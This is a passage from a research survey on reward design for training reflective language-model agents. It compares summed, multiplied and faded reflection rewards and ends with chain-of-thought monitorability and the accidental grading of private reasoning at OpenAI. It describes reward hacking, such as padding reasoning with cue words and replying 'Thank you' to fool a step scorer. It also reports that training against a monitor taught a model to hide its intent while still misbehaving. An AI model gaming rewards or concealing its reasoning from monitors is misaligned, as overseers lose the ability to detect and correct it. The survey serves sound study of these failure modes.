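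The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 21 rollouts per question and compared three ways of using the rewards:

| Training | Search results contain the answer (score out of 0.5) | Exact match with the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 4.7 |
| Outcome reward only | 0 | 0 |
| All rewards in one sum | 0.37 | 33.5 |
| MT-GRPO | 0.39 | 50.1 |

The outcome-only agent gradually stopped searching. The other two searched about equally well, so most of the 16.6-point difference between them came from their final answers. A plausible reason is that summing the two rewards lets a good search raise the advantage of a wrong answer, whereas in MT-GRPO the answer turn's advantage depends only on the outcome. MT-GRPO both assigns rewards to turns and normalises them separately, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed to the gain.

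The number of rollouts this method needs grows exponentially with the number of turns. In the general version, each turn's advantage includes the discounted advantages of all later turns. The trainer samples a group of continuations from every intermediate point so that it compares only continuations with the same history. This takes G^(K−1) rollouts for a group size of G and K turns. With Zhu's eight rollouts and six turns, that would be 32,768 rollouts per question. All rollouts must also have the same number of turns, so the agent cannot accept a query and stop early.

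*MTDrive* (2026), which trains a model to plan a car's path over several turns, uses less compute by comparing each turn with the same turn in other rollouts and applying the result only to that turn's tokens. But the rollouts may have diverged by then, so a good reflection on a hopeless query could be compared with a poor one on an easy query. *Turn-PPO* (2025) argues that methods like MT-GRPO often need their turn weights tuned by hand, and instead trains a second network to estimate the value of each turn.

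### A product that any zero cancels

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, train models that take images as well as text. Their total reward is

R = 0.9 · (judgement × thinking × answer) + 0.1 · format.

The judgement is 1 if the model correctly decided whether the question needed detailed reasoning. The thinking score is the average of three yes-or-no checks by another language model, covering the logic, the facts and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. It applies to all the reasoning, not just the reflection. The answer score is 1 if the answer is correct.

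Shu and colleagues compare the product to a logical AND gate, which would give a reward only when everything is right. The product is slightly more lenient because the thinking score is an average. A right answer whose reasoning passes one of the three checks still earns 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.4, assuming the judgement and the format are correct. The reward drops to 0.1 if the reasoning fails all three checks, or if the answer is wrong despite good reasoning.

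Multiplying the three scores worked better than taking their plain average, by 3.3 points on the maths benchmark MathVision (49.4% against 46.1%), 3.1 on LogicVista and 2.3 on MMMU. Shu and colleagues attribute the difference to reward hacking under the average, where a model makes up for bad reasoning with a correct answer.

The average was a weak baseline, though. It gives the answer only a third of the weight, so a wrong answer with perfect marks for judgement and thinking gets 0.67, twice as much as a right answer with zero for both. A model trained on the answer alone scored 47.3% on MathVision and 61.4% on LogicVista, compared with 46.1% and 60.7% for one trained on the average. The comparison shows that equal weights are a bad idea, but it doesn't test whether the product would beat a sum that gives the answer most of the weight.

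Multiplying the two rewards also slows the learning of a skill that is rewarded only when another succeeds. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to judge whether an image matches its description and, if not, to draw a box around the error. With a product, the box earns a reward only if the judgement is correct. They prove that if the judgement accuracy is p, the average training signal for the box is multiplied by p, and its signal-to-noise ratio falls by at least as much. For a database agent that answers one question in ten correctly, a product would give no reward to nine in ten of its good reflections.

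The difference in their experiments was small. Training on judgements and boxes as separate tasks raised the score on a benchmark of such judgements from 0.661 to 0.668 for one model and from 0.671 to 0.680 for another. Separate training also used extra copies of the mismatched images to train the boxes, which may account for some of the gain.

### Good reflections next to wrong answers

The forms differ most when the answer is wrong. Here are the advantages in the two example groups, with α = 0.1 and without GDPO's batch step:

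| Form | Honest failure, mixed group: query | Honest failure, mixed group: verdict | Mistaken "right", mixed group: verdict | Honest failure, all fail: query | Honest failure, all fail: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | −0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| GDPO | −0.90 | −0.90 | −1.10 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Separate advantages | −1.00 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.17 |
| Sum with a bonus for right answers only | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
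| Product r·c | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

The product gives a wrong answer the same reward whether or not the agent recognizes that it is wrong. It also gives −0.58 to rollout 2, where the agent needlessly doubted a right answer, as if the query had been wrong. Since a verdict of "wrong" earns zero whether or not it is accurate, an agent trained this way would do best never to write it. SAIL-RL avoids this problem because its thinking score does not depend on the model predicting its own success.

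A sum has the opposite weakness when a judge scores the text, because a fluent, confident reflection can score highly even when the answer is wrong. A small weight limits the damage in a group with both successes and failures. When every rollout fails, the weight cancels, and the rollout with the highest-scored reflection gets a large positive advantage that also reinforces its wrong query. Such groups are common on hard tasks, and the judge's score would be the only source of reward in them.

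Separate advantages work best when a program can check the verdict, because they can reward the criticism and penalise the query in the same rollout. They require a reliable way to tell the criticism from the query, which a fixed format provides. Multiplying the two rewards is safer when a fallible judge scores the reasoning, but the agent then learns nothing from a good reflection if the answer is wrong.

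## How is the weight of the reflection reward chosen and justified?

Adding a reflection reward to an outcome reward requires a weight, and researchers have chosen very different ones, as two more methods help show. In *SophiaVL-R1*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer questions about images, while a second model scores its reasoning from 0 to 1. In *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025) train an agent called TIRESRAG-R1 that searches Wikipedia, answers a question, and may then reflect and answer again. Its reflection reward is +1 for changing a wrong answer to a right one, −1 for the reverse and 0 otherwise.

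| Method | What earns the extra reward | Weight, if a right answer earns 1 | Basis for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefGRPO | An accurate verdict | 0.1, then 0 for the last third of training | A sweep of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on one model |
| RLCR | An accurate confidence | 1 | A proof about the reward as a whole |
| SophiaVL-R1 | Good reasoning, as scored by a model | 0.3, fading to 0.11 | None given for the 0.3 |
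| TIRESRAG-R1 | Correcting a wrong answer | 0.3, fading near the end | A comparison of four mixes on one model |

Some methods from earlier sections use much larger numbers, but these mean something different. OPERA's 0.7 applies to tasks without an outcome reward, and SCoRe's 10 in effect strengthens the outcome reward for the second answer.

### What a sweep can settle

Zhu's sweep found that a larger weight gave better verdicts but fewer right answers, so choosing the best weight requires deciding how much credit to give an admission of failure. Zhu uses the Chow score, a measure from statistics, which gives 1 point for a right answer that the agent stands by, 0.1 for any answer that it marks as a failure, and 0 for a wrong answer that it stands by. The schedule that drops the weight to zero scored highest at 73.1, compared with 72.6 for a constant weight of 0.1 and 71.9 for a constant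 weight of 0.2.

Which agent ranks higher depends on how much an admission of failure is worth relative to a right answer. The published figures imply that the agent with a constant weight of 0.2 marked about 22% of its wrong answers as failures, compared with 13% for the agent whose weight followed the schedule. The constant-weight agent would rank higher if an admission were worth a little more than half a right answer, which is plausible for someone who would otherwise act on a wrong customer count.

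TIRESRAG-R1 rewards reflection, reasoning quality and finding enough evidence. He et al. tried giving each reward the highest weight in turn, as well as weighting all three equally, and got the best results with 0.6 for reasoning quality and 0.3 for each of the other two. They tested reflection only at weights of 0.3 and 0.6, and at 0 in a separate experiment, where removing the reward lowered the average exact-match score on four question sets from 39.3% to 31.5%.

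Ordinary GRPO, with none of the three extra rewards, scored 33.8%, which is oddly better than training with two of them. This weakens what otherwise looks like strong support for a positive weight. The training rule also contains at least seven other hand-set numbers, and the best mix of rewards may depend on them.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

For one kind of bonus, theory makes the choice of weight much less dangerous. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave an agent's best policy the same. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the answer is a bonus of the form

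F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the situation before a step and s′ the situation after it. The function Φ, called the potential, assigns a number to every situation, and it must be 0 once the task is over. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus of another form will change the best policy in some task.

Suppose that Φ is an estimate of the database agent's chance of success. A rollout with three steps might go like this:

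| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first query returns 412 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| "A customer may appear twice." | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| The agent submits a second query | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |

The bonuses total (0.3 − 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.3) + (0 − 0.7) = −0.5. Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting value remains. Every rollout of the question has the same starting value, so the total is −0.5 whatever the agent writes. Multiplying the bonus by α makes the total −0.5α for every rollout, so no weight can change which policy is best.

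The same property makes this bonus useless in a method like Zhu's, which sums a rollout's rewards before normalising them, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and the constant cancels out. The bonus can help only if the trainer credits steps separately and can therefore give the reflection its +0.4 before the final result is known.

A flat bonus for each reflection does not fit the potential-based formula. At 0.2 per reflection, six reflections and a wrong answer earn 1.2, while a right answer without reflection earns 1. To fit the formula, Φ would have to increase with each reflection, and the last step would have to subtract the whole 1.2. Ng and colleagues cite an agent on a simulated bicycle that received a bonus for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, and learned to ride in circles.

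OPERA's count of productive reflections has the same flaw, though its cap limits the effect. A potential-based version would use the change in the reference's probability. The doubt about refunds in the earlier example lowered that probability from 40% to 30%, so it would reduce the agent's reward by 0.1.

TIRESRAG-R1's reflection reward looks more like a difference in potential, but no later step subtracts it. An agent that knows the right answer earns 1 by giving it immediately, but 1.3 by first giving a wrong answer and then correcting it. Any positive weight creates this incentive to answer wrongly first, and a smaller weight only makes it weaker. SCoRe avoids the problem by giving each attempt its own reward. He et al. report a different difficulty, which is that few of their training examples called for reflection.

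### An upper limit for accurate verdicts

Zhu's bonus isn't potential-based either, because an accurate verdict adds α to the total and nothing later subtracts it. The bonus can therefore affect which query the agent should write. A calculation shows how large α can be before the agent gets more reward by failing on purpose.

Suppose the agent chooses a query that has a probability p of being right, knows p, and then writes its verdict. Writing "right" earns p + α·p on average, and writing "wrong" earns p + α·(1 − p). An agent that judges itself as well as possible takes the better option, and so earns

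p + α · max(p, 1 − p).

When p is above 0.5, this equals (1 + α)·p, which rises with p whatever the weight α. When p is below 0.5, it equals α + (1 − α)·p, which rises with p only if α is less than 1.

| Chance that the query is right | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 40% | 0.46 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
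| 60% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2.00 |

With a reflection reward weight of α = 1.5, the agent earns 1.5 for a query that is certain to fail if it predicts the failure, but only 1.3 on average for an honest attempt with a 40% chance of success. An honest attempt earns more only if its chance of success is above α/(1 + α), which is 60% here.

The weight of a reward for stated confidence has the same limit. If the Brier term in RLCR had a weight w, an agent that honestly reported its probability p of being correct would receive an average reward of p − w·p·(1 − p). This reward rises with p over the whole range from 0 to 1 only if w is at most 1, and RLCR uses a weight of 1.

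The calculation assumes that a right answer earns 1, that the agent maximises its average reward, and that it learns nothing new from running the query. The last assumption is false for Zhu's agents, which see the result before they judge it, but a weight below 1 still prevents them from failing deliberately. An agent that makes a real attempt and always writes "wrong" is accurate with probability 1 − p, so a real attempt earns at least α + (1 − α)·p on average, which is more than the α for a certain failure.

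A bonus of α for accurate verdicts may lead the agent to prefer a query whose result is easy to judge over one that is more likely to be right. The best possible verdicts are accurate between 50% and 100% of the time, so the expected bonus can differ by at most α/2 between two queries. The agent would therefore give up at most 5 percentage points of success at α = 0.1 and 10 at α = 0.2. Zhu measured a loss of one point at α = 0.2. These limits apply to average reward, but GRPO's normalisation makes the effective weight vary from group to group.

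### Lowering the weight of an unreliable score

The bonus is always accurate when a program compares a digit with the outcome, but a judge's score may be wrong. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, prove that a faulty checker biases the update by at most G·ε, where ε is the share of actions on which the checker is wrong and G is the maximum length of ∇ log π for one action. Multiplying the reward by α also multiplies this bound by α, so halving the weight lowers the bound as much as halving the error rate. But halving the weight also halves the useful signal, so the proof doesn't identify a best weight. The proof also leaves out clipping and group normalisation.

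The same researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to play noughts and crosses and rewarded it for each move that a search program rated best. The program rates moves by simulating how the game might continue, so it is less reliable with fewer simulations. Against a strong opponent, the best possible average score is 0.

| Training | Score when playing first | Average on seven reasoning benchmarks (%) |
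|---|---|---|
| None | −0.31 | 60.9 |
| 100 simulations per move | −0.48 | 58.5 |
| 1,000 simulations | −0.13 | 61.9 |
| 10,000 simulations | −0.09 | 62.2 |

The weakest checker left the model worse than before training, even on unrelated benchmarks. This is close to a worst case, since no outcome reward counteracted the checker's errors. Yuan and colleagues also rewarded moves, and a wrong score for a reflection might do less direct harm than a wrong score for a move.

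Fan and colleagues keep the outcome reward and reduce the judge's weight when its scores look suspicious. For each question, they compute the average reasoning score of the rollouts with right answers, μ_c, and of those with wrong answers, μ_w. The trust factor is

γ = 1 if μ_c ≥ μ_w, and γ = e^(μ_c − μ_w) otherwise.

The reward at step t of a training run with T steps is

R = r + γ · α · e^(−t/T) · q,

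where q is the rollout's reasoning score and α is 0.3. The term e^(−t/T) fades the weight from its full value to 37% of it.

Suppose the judge gives the two right rollouts of the March question 0.5 and 0.6, and the two wrong ones 0.8 and 0.9. The averages are 0.55 and 0.85, so γ = e^(−0.3) = 0.74. The wrong rollouts still get a larger bonus than the right ones, but the gap is 26% smaller. Because the scores run from 0 to 1, γ can't fall below 0.37, even if the judge gives every wrong rollout 1 and every right one 0.

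To train the judge, a 3-billion-parameter model, they used about 157,000 pieces of reasoning scored by a model with 72 billion parameters. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model that learned from it, on three of the seven benchmarks and as an average over the six that use percentages:

| Training | MathVista | MMMU | MMBench | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 69.9 | 58.0 | 83.4 | 68.2 |
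| Judge's score at a constant weight | 67.4 | 56.7 | 82.6 | 67.4 |
| Judge's score with fading | 70.2 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 69.1 |
| Judge's score with fading and trust factor | 71.3 | 61.3 | 85.4 | 70.3 |
| The same, with an untrained judge | 68.4 | 57.0 | 84.0 | 68.5 |

With a constant weight, the judge's score lowered performance on five of the seven benchmarks. Gradually reducing the weight added 1.7 points to the average, and the trust factor added another 1.2. With an untrained judge, the model with the same safeguards scored about the same as with outcome rewards alone, so most of the gain seems to require a decent judge.

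Fan and colleagues also tried a trust factor based on the judge's consistency. They scored each response three times and set γ to e^(−variance of the scores). This did worse, with 69.1% on MathVista, but it was hardly a fair test, because three scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.22. This γ therefore never falls below 0.80, however much the scores disagree.

The trust factor based on comparing right and wrong answers needs some of each, so it doesn't work when every rollout in a group fails. Fading the reflection reward's weight doesn't help in these groups either, because normalisation cancels the weight.

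The trust factor also treats good reasoning with a wrong answer as a sign of a bad judge, although the score is partly meant to reward such reasoning. It would work poorly with Zhu's verdicts. If the agent judges every answer in a group to be wrong, the bonus is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. The trust factor would then cut the bonus's weight to 37%, even though every bonus is assigned correctly.

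### Fading the weight during training

Three of the four methods in the opening table reduce the weight over time, each for its own reason. Zhu wants the agent to learn accurate verdicts first and then concentrate on its queries. Fan and colleagues argue that the reasoning score is most useful early on, when good reasoning often leads to a wrong answer and bad reasoning to a lucky one. He and colleagues worry that the agent will pursue the extra rewards at the expense of right answers. They multiply all three by

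a = 1 / (1 + e^((t − 0.9T)/10)),

which stays near 1 for most of training, reaches 0.5 at the 90% mark and then drops quickly. (The pseudo-code in the paper puts t and T the other way round, which would keep the weight near zero for most of training. The formula above matches the paper's description of the curve.)

The three schedules are very different. This table gives the remaining share of the initial weight, assuming a run of 400 steps for TIRESRAG-R1:

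| Point in training | RefGRPO | SophiaVL-R1 | TIRESRAG-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 61% | 100% |
| 70% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 41% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 37% | 2% |
| Average over the run | 67% | 63% | 90% |

He and colleagues compared their schedule with constant weights, a linear decay and an early drop. Theirs was best or second best on all four question sets. The linear decay was the worst, with an average exact-match score 2.35 points lower, and He and colleagues suggest that it withdrew the extra rewards too early. Fading the weights therefore isn't always better than keeping them constant.

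The gap of 2.35 points is also small given the size of these tests. One of the four sets has 125 questions and the others have 500 each. If the two agents' answers were independent, random variation in the choice of questions alone would give the average difference a standard error of about 2 points. Using the same questions for both agents probably makes the true error somewhat smaller, but differences between training runs would add to it.

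Fan and colleagues also found that decaying the weight linearly worked slightly worse than their exponential decay, scoring 70.2% against 71.3% on MathVista and 84.1% against 85.4% on MMBench. Both schedules cover the same range of weights, so they are nearly the same. Fan and colleagues conclude that the exact shape of the decay matters less than reducing the weight gradually.

Fading the weight lowers its average as well as changing when it applies, so it is unclear whether the timing matters or only the total amount of extra reward. SophiaVL-R1's weight averages 0.19 over the run, and a constant 0.19 might have done just as well as a fade from 0.3. Similarly, a constant weight of about 0.07, RefGRPO's average, might have matched its schedule. In TIRESRAG-R1's comparison, a linear decay to zero would halve the total, which could by itself explain the decay's poor result. None of the three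 papers compares its schedule with a constant weight equal to the schedule's average.

It is also unclear how long a skill lasts after its reward is removed. In Zhu's experiments, the bonus is absent for the last two of six passes through the training questions, and the verdicts stay nearly as accurate as with a constant weight. Outcome rewards don't consistently push the last verdict in any direction, which may be why it stays accurate. But they don't maintain its accuracy either, so it could drift if training without the bonus went on much longer.

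### Weights that adapt to the rewards

A fixed schedule does not adjust to what the agent has already learned. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights from the rewards in each batch. It calculates each reward's coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and makes the weights proportional to the CVs. A reward that is nearly the same for all rollouts gets a low weight, on the theory that its remaining variation is mostly noise.

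SAW raised overall accuracy on tool calling by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points in four comparisons, which covered two model sizes, each with GRPO and GDPO. On summarisation, it raised a judge's score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. These gains are small, but SAW added less than 3% to training time, while another method that computes separate updates for each reward added about 160% to 190%.

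These experiments rewarded correctness and format, or quality and conciseness, so they don't show how SAW would handle reflection. Zhu's figures allow a rough estimate. The 7B agent trained on outcomes alone was right 75.1% of the time, and 76.2% of its verdicts were accurate. For a reward of 1 or 0, these averages imply CVs of 0.58 and 0.56. SAW would therefore give the verdict about 97% of the outcome's weight, which is nearly ten times Zhu's 0.1 and just under the limit of 1 derived above. If the verdicts were less accurate than the queries, the verdict's weight would exceed that limit. He and colleagues allow trainers to multiply the adaptive weights by fixed priorities, but someone still has to choose those priorities.

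The rule also depends on where zero falls on a reward's scale. A reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a CV of 1, but adding 3 to it lowers the CV to 0.14 without changing what the agent can learn. This matters for the tool-calling results, because the correctness reward started at −3 and the researchers had to shift it upwards. The correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and SAW then moved weight to the format reward. If a reflection reward replaced the format reward, the rule could increase reflection's share of the weight late in training, whereas the fading schedules reduce it.

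*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each reward's weight according to how far its average is from the maximum. The paper's method, SA-MRPO, normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then multiplies its weight by (1 − m)^k, where m is the batch's average reward as a share of the possible range and k controls the strength of the effect.

A rollout with a wrong query and an honest verdict might have advantages of −1 for the outcome and +1.5 for the verdict. With equal weights, the sum is +0.5, so training reinforces the whole rollout, including the wrong query. If verdicts are already 90% accurate but only half the queries are right, k = 1 gives the verdict a weight of 0.1 and the outcome a weight of 0.5. The sum is then 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.35, so training discourages the rollout.

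In maths experiments that combined correctness with rewards for length and format, SA-MRPO beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5% on AIME 2024. On a task where the model had to adjust how much it reasoned to suit each question, accuracy rose by 3.8% on average. The main maths comparisons use one training run per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues point out that training can't always close the gap between a reward and its maximum. This is a particular problem for verdicts. If a query result leaves real doubt, no agent can judge it perfectly, and SA-MRPO would keep giving weight to an improvement the agent can't make.

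### Does a tuned weight carry over?

The best evidence for a weight of 0.1 comes from Zhu, whose schedule raised both task accuracy and reflection accuracy on all three models. The sweep covered only one model, however, so another weight might suit the other two better.

He et al. also used the same reward weights with Reinforce++, an algorithm that normalises rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group, as GRPO does. When training started from a base model, the average exact-match score was about the same as with GRPO (36.9% against 37.5%). When it started from an instruction-tuned model, the score was lower (34.7% against 39.3%). They did not retune the weights or run Reinforce++ with outcome rewards alone, so the drop could come from the weights or from the algorithm.

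None of these studies tunes a reflection weight on one kind of task and then tests it on another. The weight would probably transfer poorly, because tasks differ in the harm from a missed failure and in the share of groups where every rollout fails and the weight has no effect. TIRESRAG-R1's schedule also depends on the length of the run, because the 10 in its formula is a fixed number of steps. In a run of 400 steps, the extra rewards have almost vanished by the end, but in a run of 100, they still have 27% of their initial weight.

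## What side effects follow when reasoning text earns reward?

If an agent can raise its reflection score without reflecting any better, even a well-chosen weight does little good. Rewarding reasoning can also make it less informative to developers, who read it to catch misbehaviour.

### Rewarding the look of reasoning

In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) trained Qwen3 models on multiple-choice medical questions that require chaining several facts together. One of the rewards they tried scored "thinking quality" with a fixed formula. Any reasoning longer than 20 characters earned half of the score. Another 30% depended on how many words such as "first", "then", "therefore" and "finally" it contained, and the last 20% on numbered lists. Repetition reduced the score.

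A database agent could easily exploit this formula. If it writes "This counts orders, so a repeat customer appears twice", it has found the error in the March query but earns only the half point for length. If it writes "1. First, I read the result. 2. Then, I checked it. Therefore, it is finally right", it has approved the wrong query but earns points in all three categories. Kansal and Jha found that the reward was often unstable and led to reward hacking, with the model producing reasoning that did not help it.

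It is unclear how much the reward for cue words lowered the model's score, because Kansal and Jha report no result for it without the similarity and path rewards. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.9% after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised that to 79.5%, while a mix of four rewards, including the one for cue words, lowered it to 55.2%. But a mix of just two rewards, for correct answers and for mentioning the relevant facts, also lowered it, to 68.0%, so the cue-word reward was evidently not the only cause.

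Kansal and Jha sampled only two rollouts per question, which may have made matters worse. With two rollouts, GRPO's normalisation gives the higher-scoring one +1 and the other −1, however small the difference. If the two are otherwise equal, training reinforces the one with an extra "therefore".

The reward that worked best, at 82.2%, combined a penalty for wrong answers with a score for naming the medical entities in a reference chain of facts. The score is 1.2 times the share of entities named, plus 0.3 if the reasoning names at least two, for a maximum of 1.5. Each entity counts only once, so repetition earns nothing. This combination also has a loophole, because a right answer earns only 0.1 and a wrong one −1. A response that names every entity but gets the answer wrong therefore earns 0.5 in total, five times as much as one that gets the answer right but names none.

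### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

Even when a learned scorer judges whether each step is correct instead of counting words, an agent can still earn more reward by padding its reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with its own reward plus all the later ones, so when most steps score above zero, the total grows with the number of steps. Suppose a reasoning step scores 0.8 and the query after it scores 0.6, for a total of 1.4. Adding three remarks like "let me double-check", at 0.5 each, would raise the total to 2.9.

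*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the lowest score instead. In the example, the padding would lower the result from 0.6 to 0.5. The paper's method, PURE, credits the lowest-scoring step and every step before it with that lowest score, and credits later steps with zero. In practice, it multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), where T is 0.1, so that nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. The rest of the training code can then add up the weighted scores as usual.

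Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a wrong solution from a training run. The first three steps only plan, and the other six carry out the solution. The example leaves out the baseline and uses a milder T of 1:

| Step | Score | Credit with sums | Credit with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2. Planning | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3. Planning | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
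| 4. Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5. Solution, first error | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6. Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7. Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8. Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9. Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When step rewards are summed, training makes planning much more likely and attempting a solution less likely. Cheng and colleagues therefore saw the model learn to write plans without solving the problem, a hack slightly different from padding. PURE instead makes every step less likely, especially the first error.

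They trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems, using a scorer that had learned from human labels of individual steps. With sums, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter maths model had fallen to around 30%, below where it started. The results with PURE were much better:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Average of five benchmarks | AMC23 | Average of the other four |
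|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| PURE, step scores only | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| PURE, plus outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

Nearly all of the last row's lead comes from AMC23, a test of only 40 problems. The combination also came first on the other two models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points, so it probably does help, but by less than the headline figure of 53.3% suggests. The gain in speed is clearer. Training with step scores reached the same accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems in about 30% of the steps. (Cheng and colleagues give an average of 49.3% for step scores alone, but the five scores they list average 48.3%.)

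Taking the minimum of the step scores delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At around step 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer gives these replies high marks because it processes text from left to right, with no information about whether a solution will follow. Outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems stopped this, but a run on another model, in which Cheng and colleagues had doubled the step rewards, still failed despite them. That model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Treating such solutions as wrong did not help much, because the model produced forms of repetition that the detector missed.

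Using the minimum step score can also leave reflection without credit. Suppose the database agent's first query scores −0.5, its accurate criticism 0.9 and its corrected query 0.8. The minimum is −0.5 whether or not the agent corrects itself, and the criticism comes after the worst step, so it gets no credit from the step scores. The minimum suits a proof, where one false step ruins the rest, much better than it suits an agent that is supposed to make mistakes and then fix them.

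### What the other defences cost

Caps on the reflection reward, such as OPERA's, limit how much an agent can gain by repeating itself. The agent can still reach the cap with empty remarks if the scoring method credits them, and a useful reflection beyond the cap earns almost nothing.

A gate such as SAIL-RL's product of rewards withholds the reward for reasoning text when the answer is wrong, even if the text accurately criticizes that answer. Padding still earns the reward when the answer is right.

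The third defence is to reward a reflection only if the next attempt goes better. Empty remarks then earn little reward on average, but each check takes at least one more attempt, and some retries succeed by luck. Cheng and colleagues' fix is less demanding because it only needs known answers to some of the problems. About 800 were enough in their main experiment.

### Why developers avoid grading private reasoning

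All these defences aim to keep the score tied to the task, but they do not ensure that the reasoning text stays honest. Overseers depend on that honesty for monitorability, which is how well they can learn what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models which think in human language give overseers an unusual chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They add that this chance may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

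In 2025, OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor one of its most advanced models for reward hacking on coding tasks. The monitor did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI also found that training against such a monitor can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. Developers therefore try to hide a model's private reasoning, the text it writes before its visible answer, from anything that sets the reward.

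Rewarding only the visible output may not prevent training from changing the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. First, a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe as well. Second, because the output depends on the reasoning before it, safe-looking reasoning tends to precede safe-looking outputs, so training reinforces both.

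Monitorability may also decline for reasons unrelated to grading. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Neither ability measures monitorability perfectly, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

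### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had graded some private reasoning by mistake, because some of the language models that graded transcripts during reinforcement learning could see it. OpenAI found the error after it built an automatic detection system and ran it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the rollouts. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's evidence about the consequences. Redwood saw a draft of OpenAI's analysis and persuaded the company to add several missing facts.

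To look for damage, OpenAI first compared rewards from graders that could see the reasoning with rewards from graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference. A monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability* also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI then repeated the training for a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again the score did not change. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

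The third check used experiments that deliberately put reward pressure on particular features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. These features did not change substantially under various amounts of training. All but one of the experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accidental grading had affected in any released model. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading had probably not substantially affected monitorability.

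Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident had raised about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these tests to detect. Graders that could see the reasoning disagreed with those that couldn't about as often as two graders with slightly different prompts disagree, so the tests could miss an effect that occurs in 1% of cases.

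The review gives an example of what the tests could miss. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader marked it down only there, the model might learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning while its monitorability score stayed the same. The affected rollouts were 1.5% of the total, so this would involve 15 rollouts in a million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, which appears to be a slip. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that this scenario was unlikely but that they could not share their reasons.

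Even a rate of fifteen in a million can matter because modern training runs are enormous. The reviewer estimated that GPT-5.4 Thinking's run may have covered ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning swayed the grader in 1% of the affected rollouts, that would be about 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more than in almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI's own experiments partly address this concern, but they tested features such as confidence, and a habit of mentioning bad intentions might disappear faster. The reviewer put the chance that the model had learned to suppress signs of misalignment at roughly 3%. Even if it had, its reasoning would probably still reveal an actual attempt to do damage.

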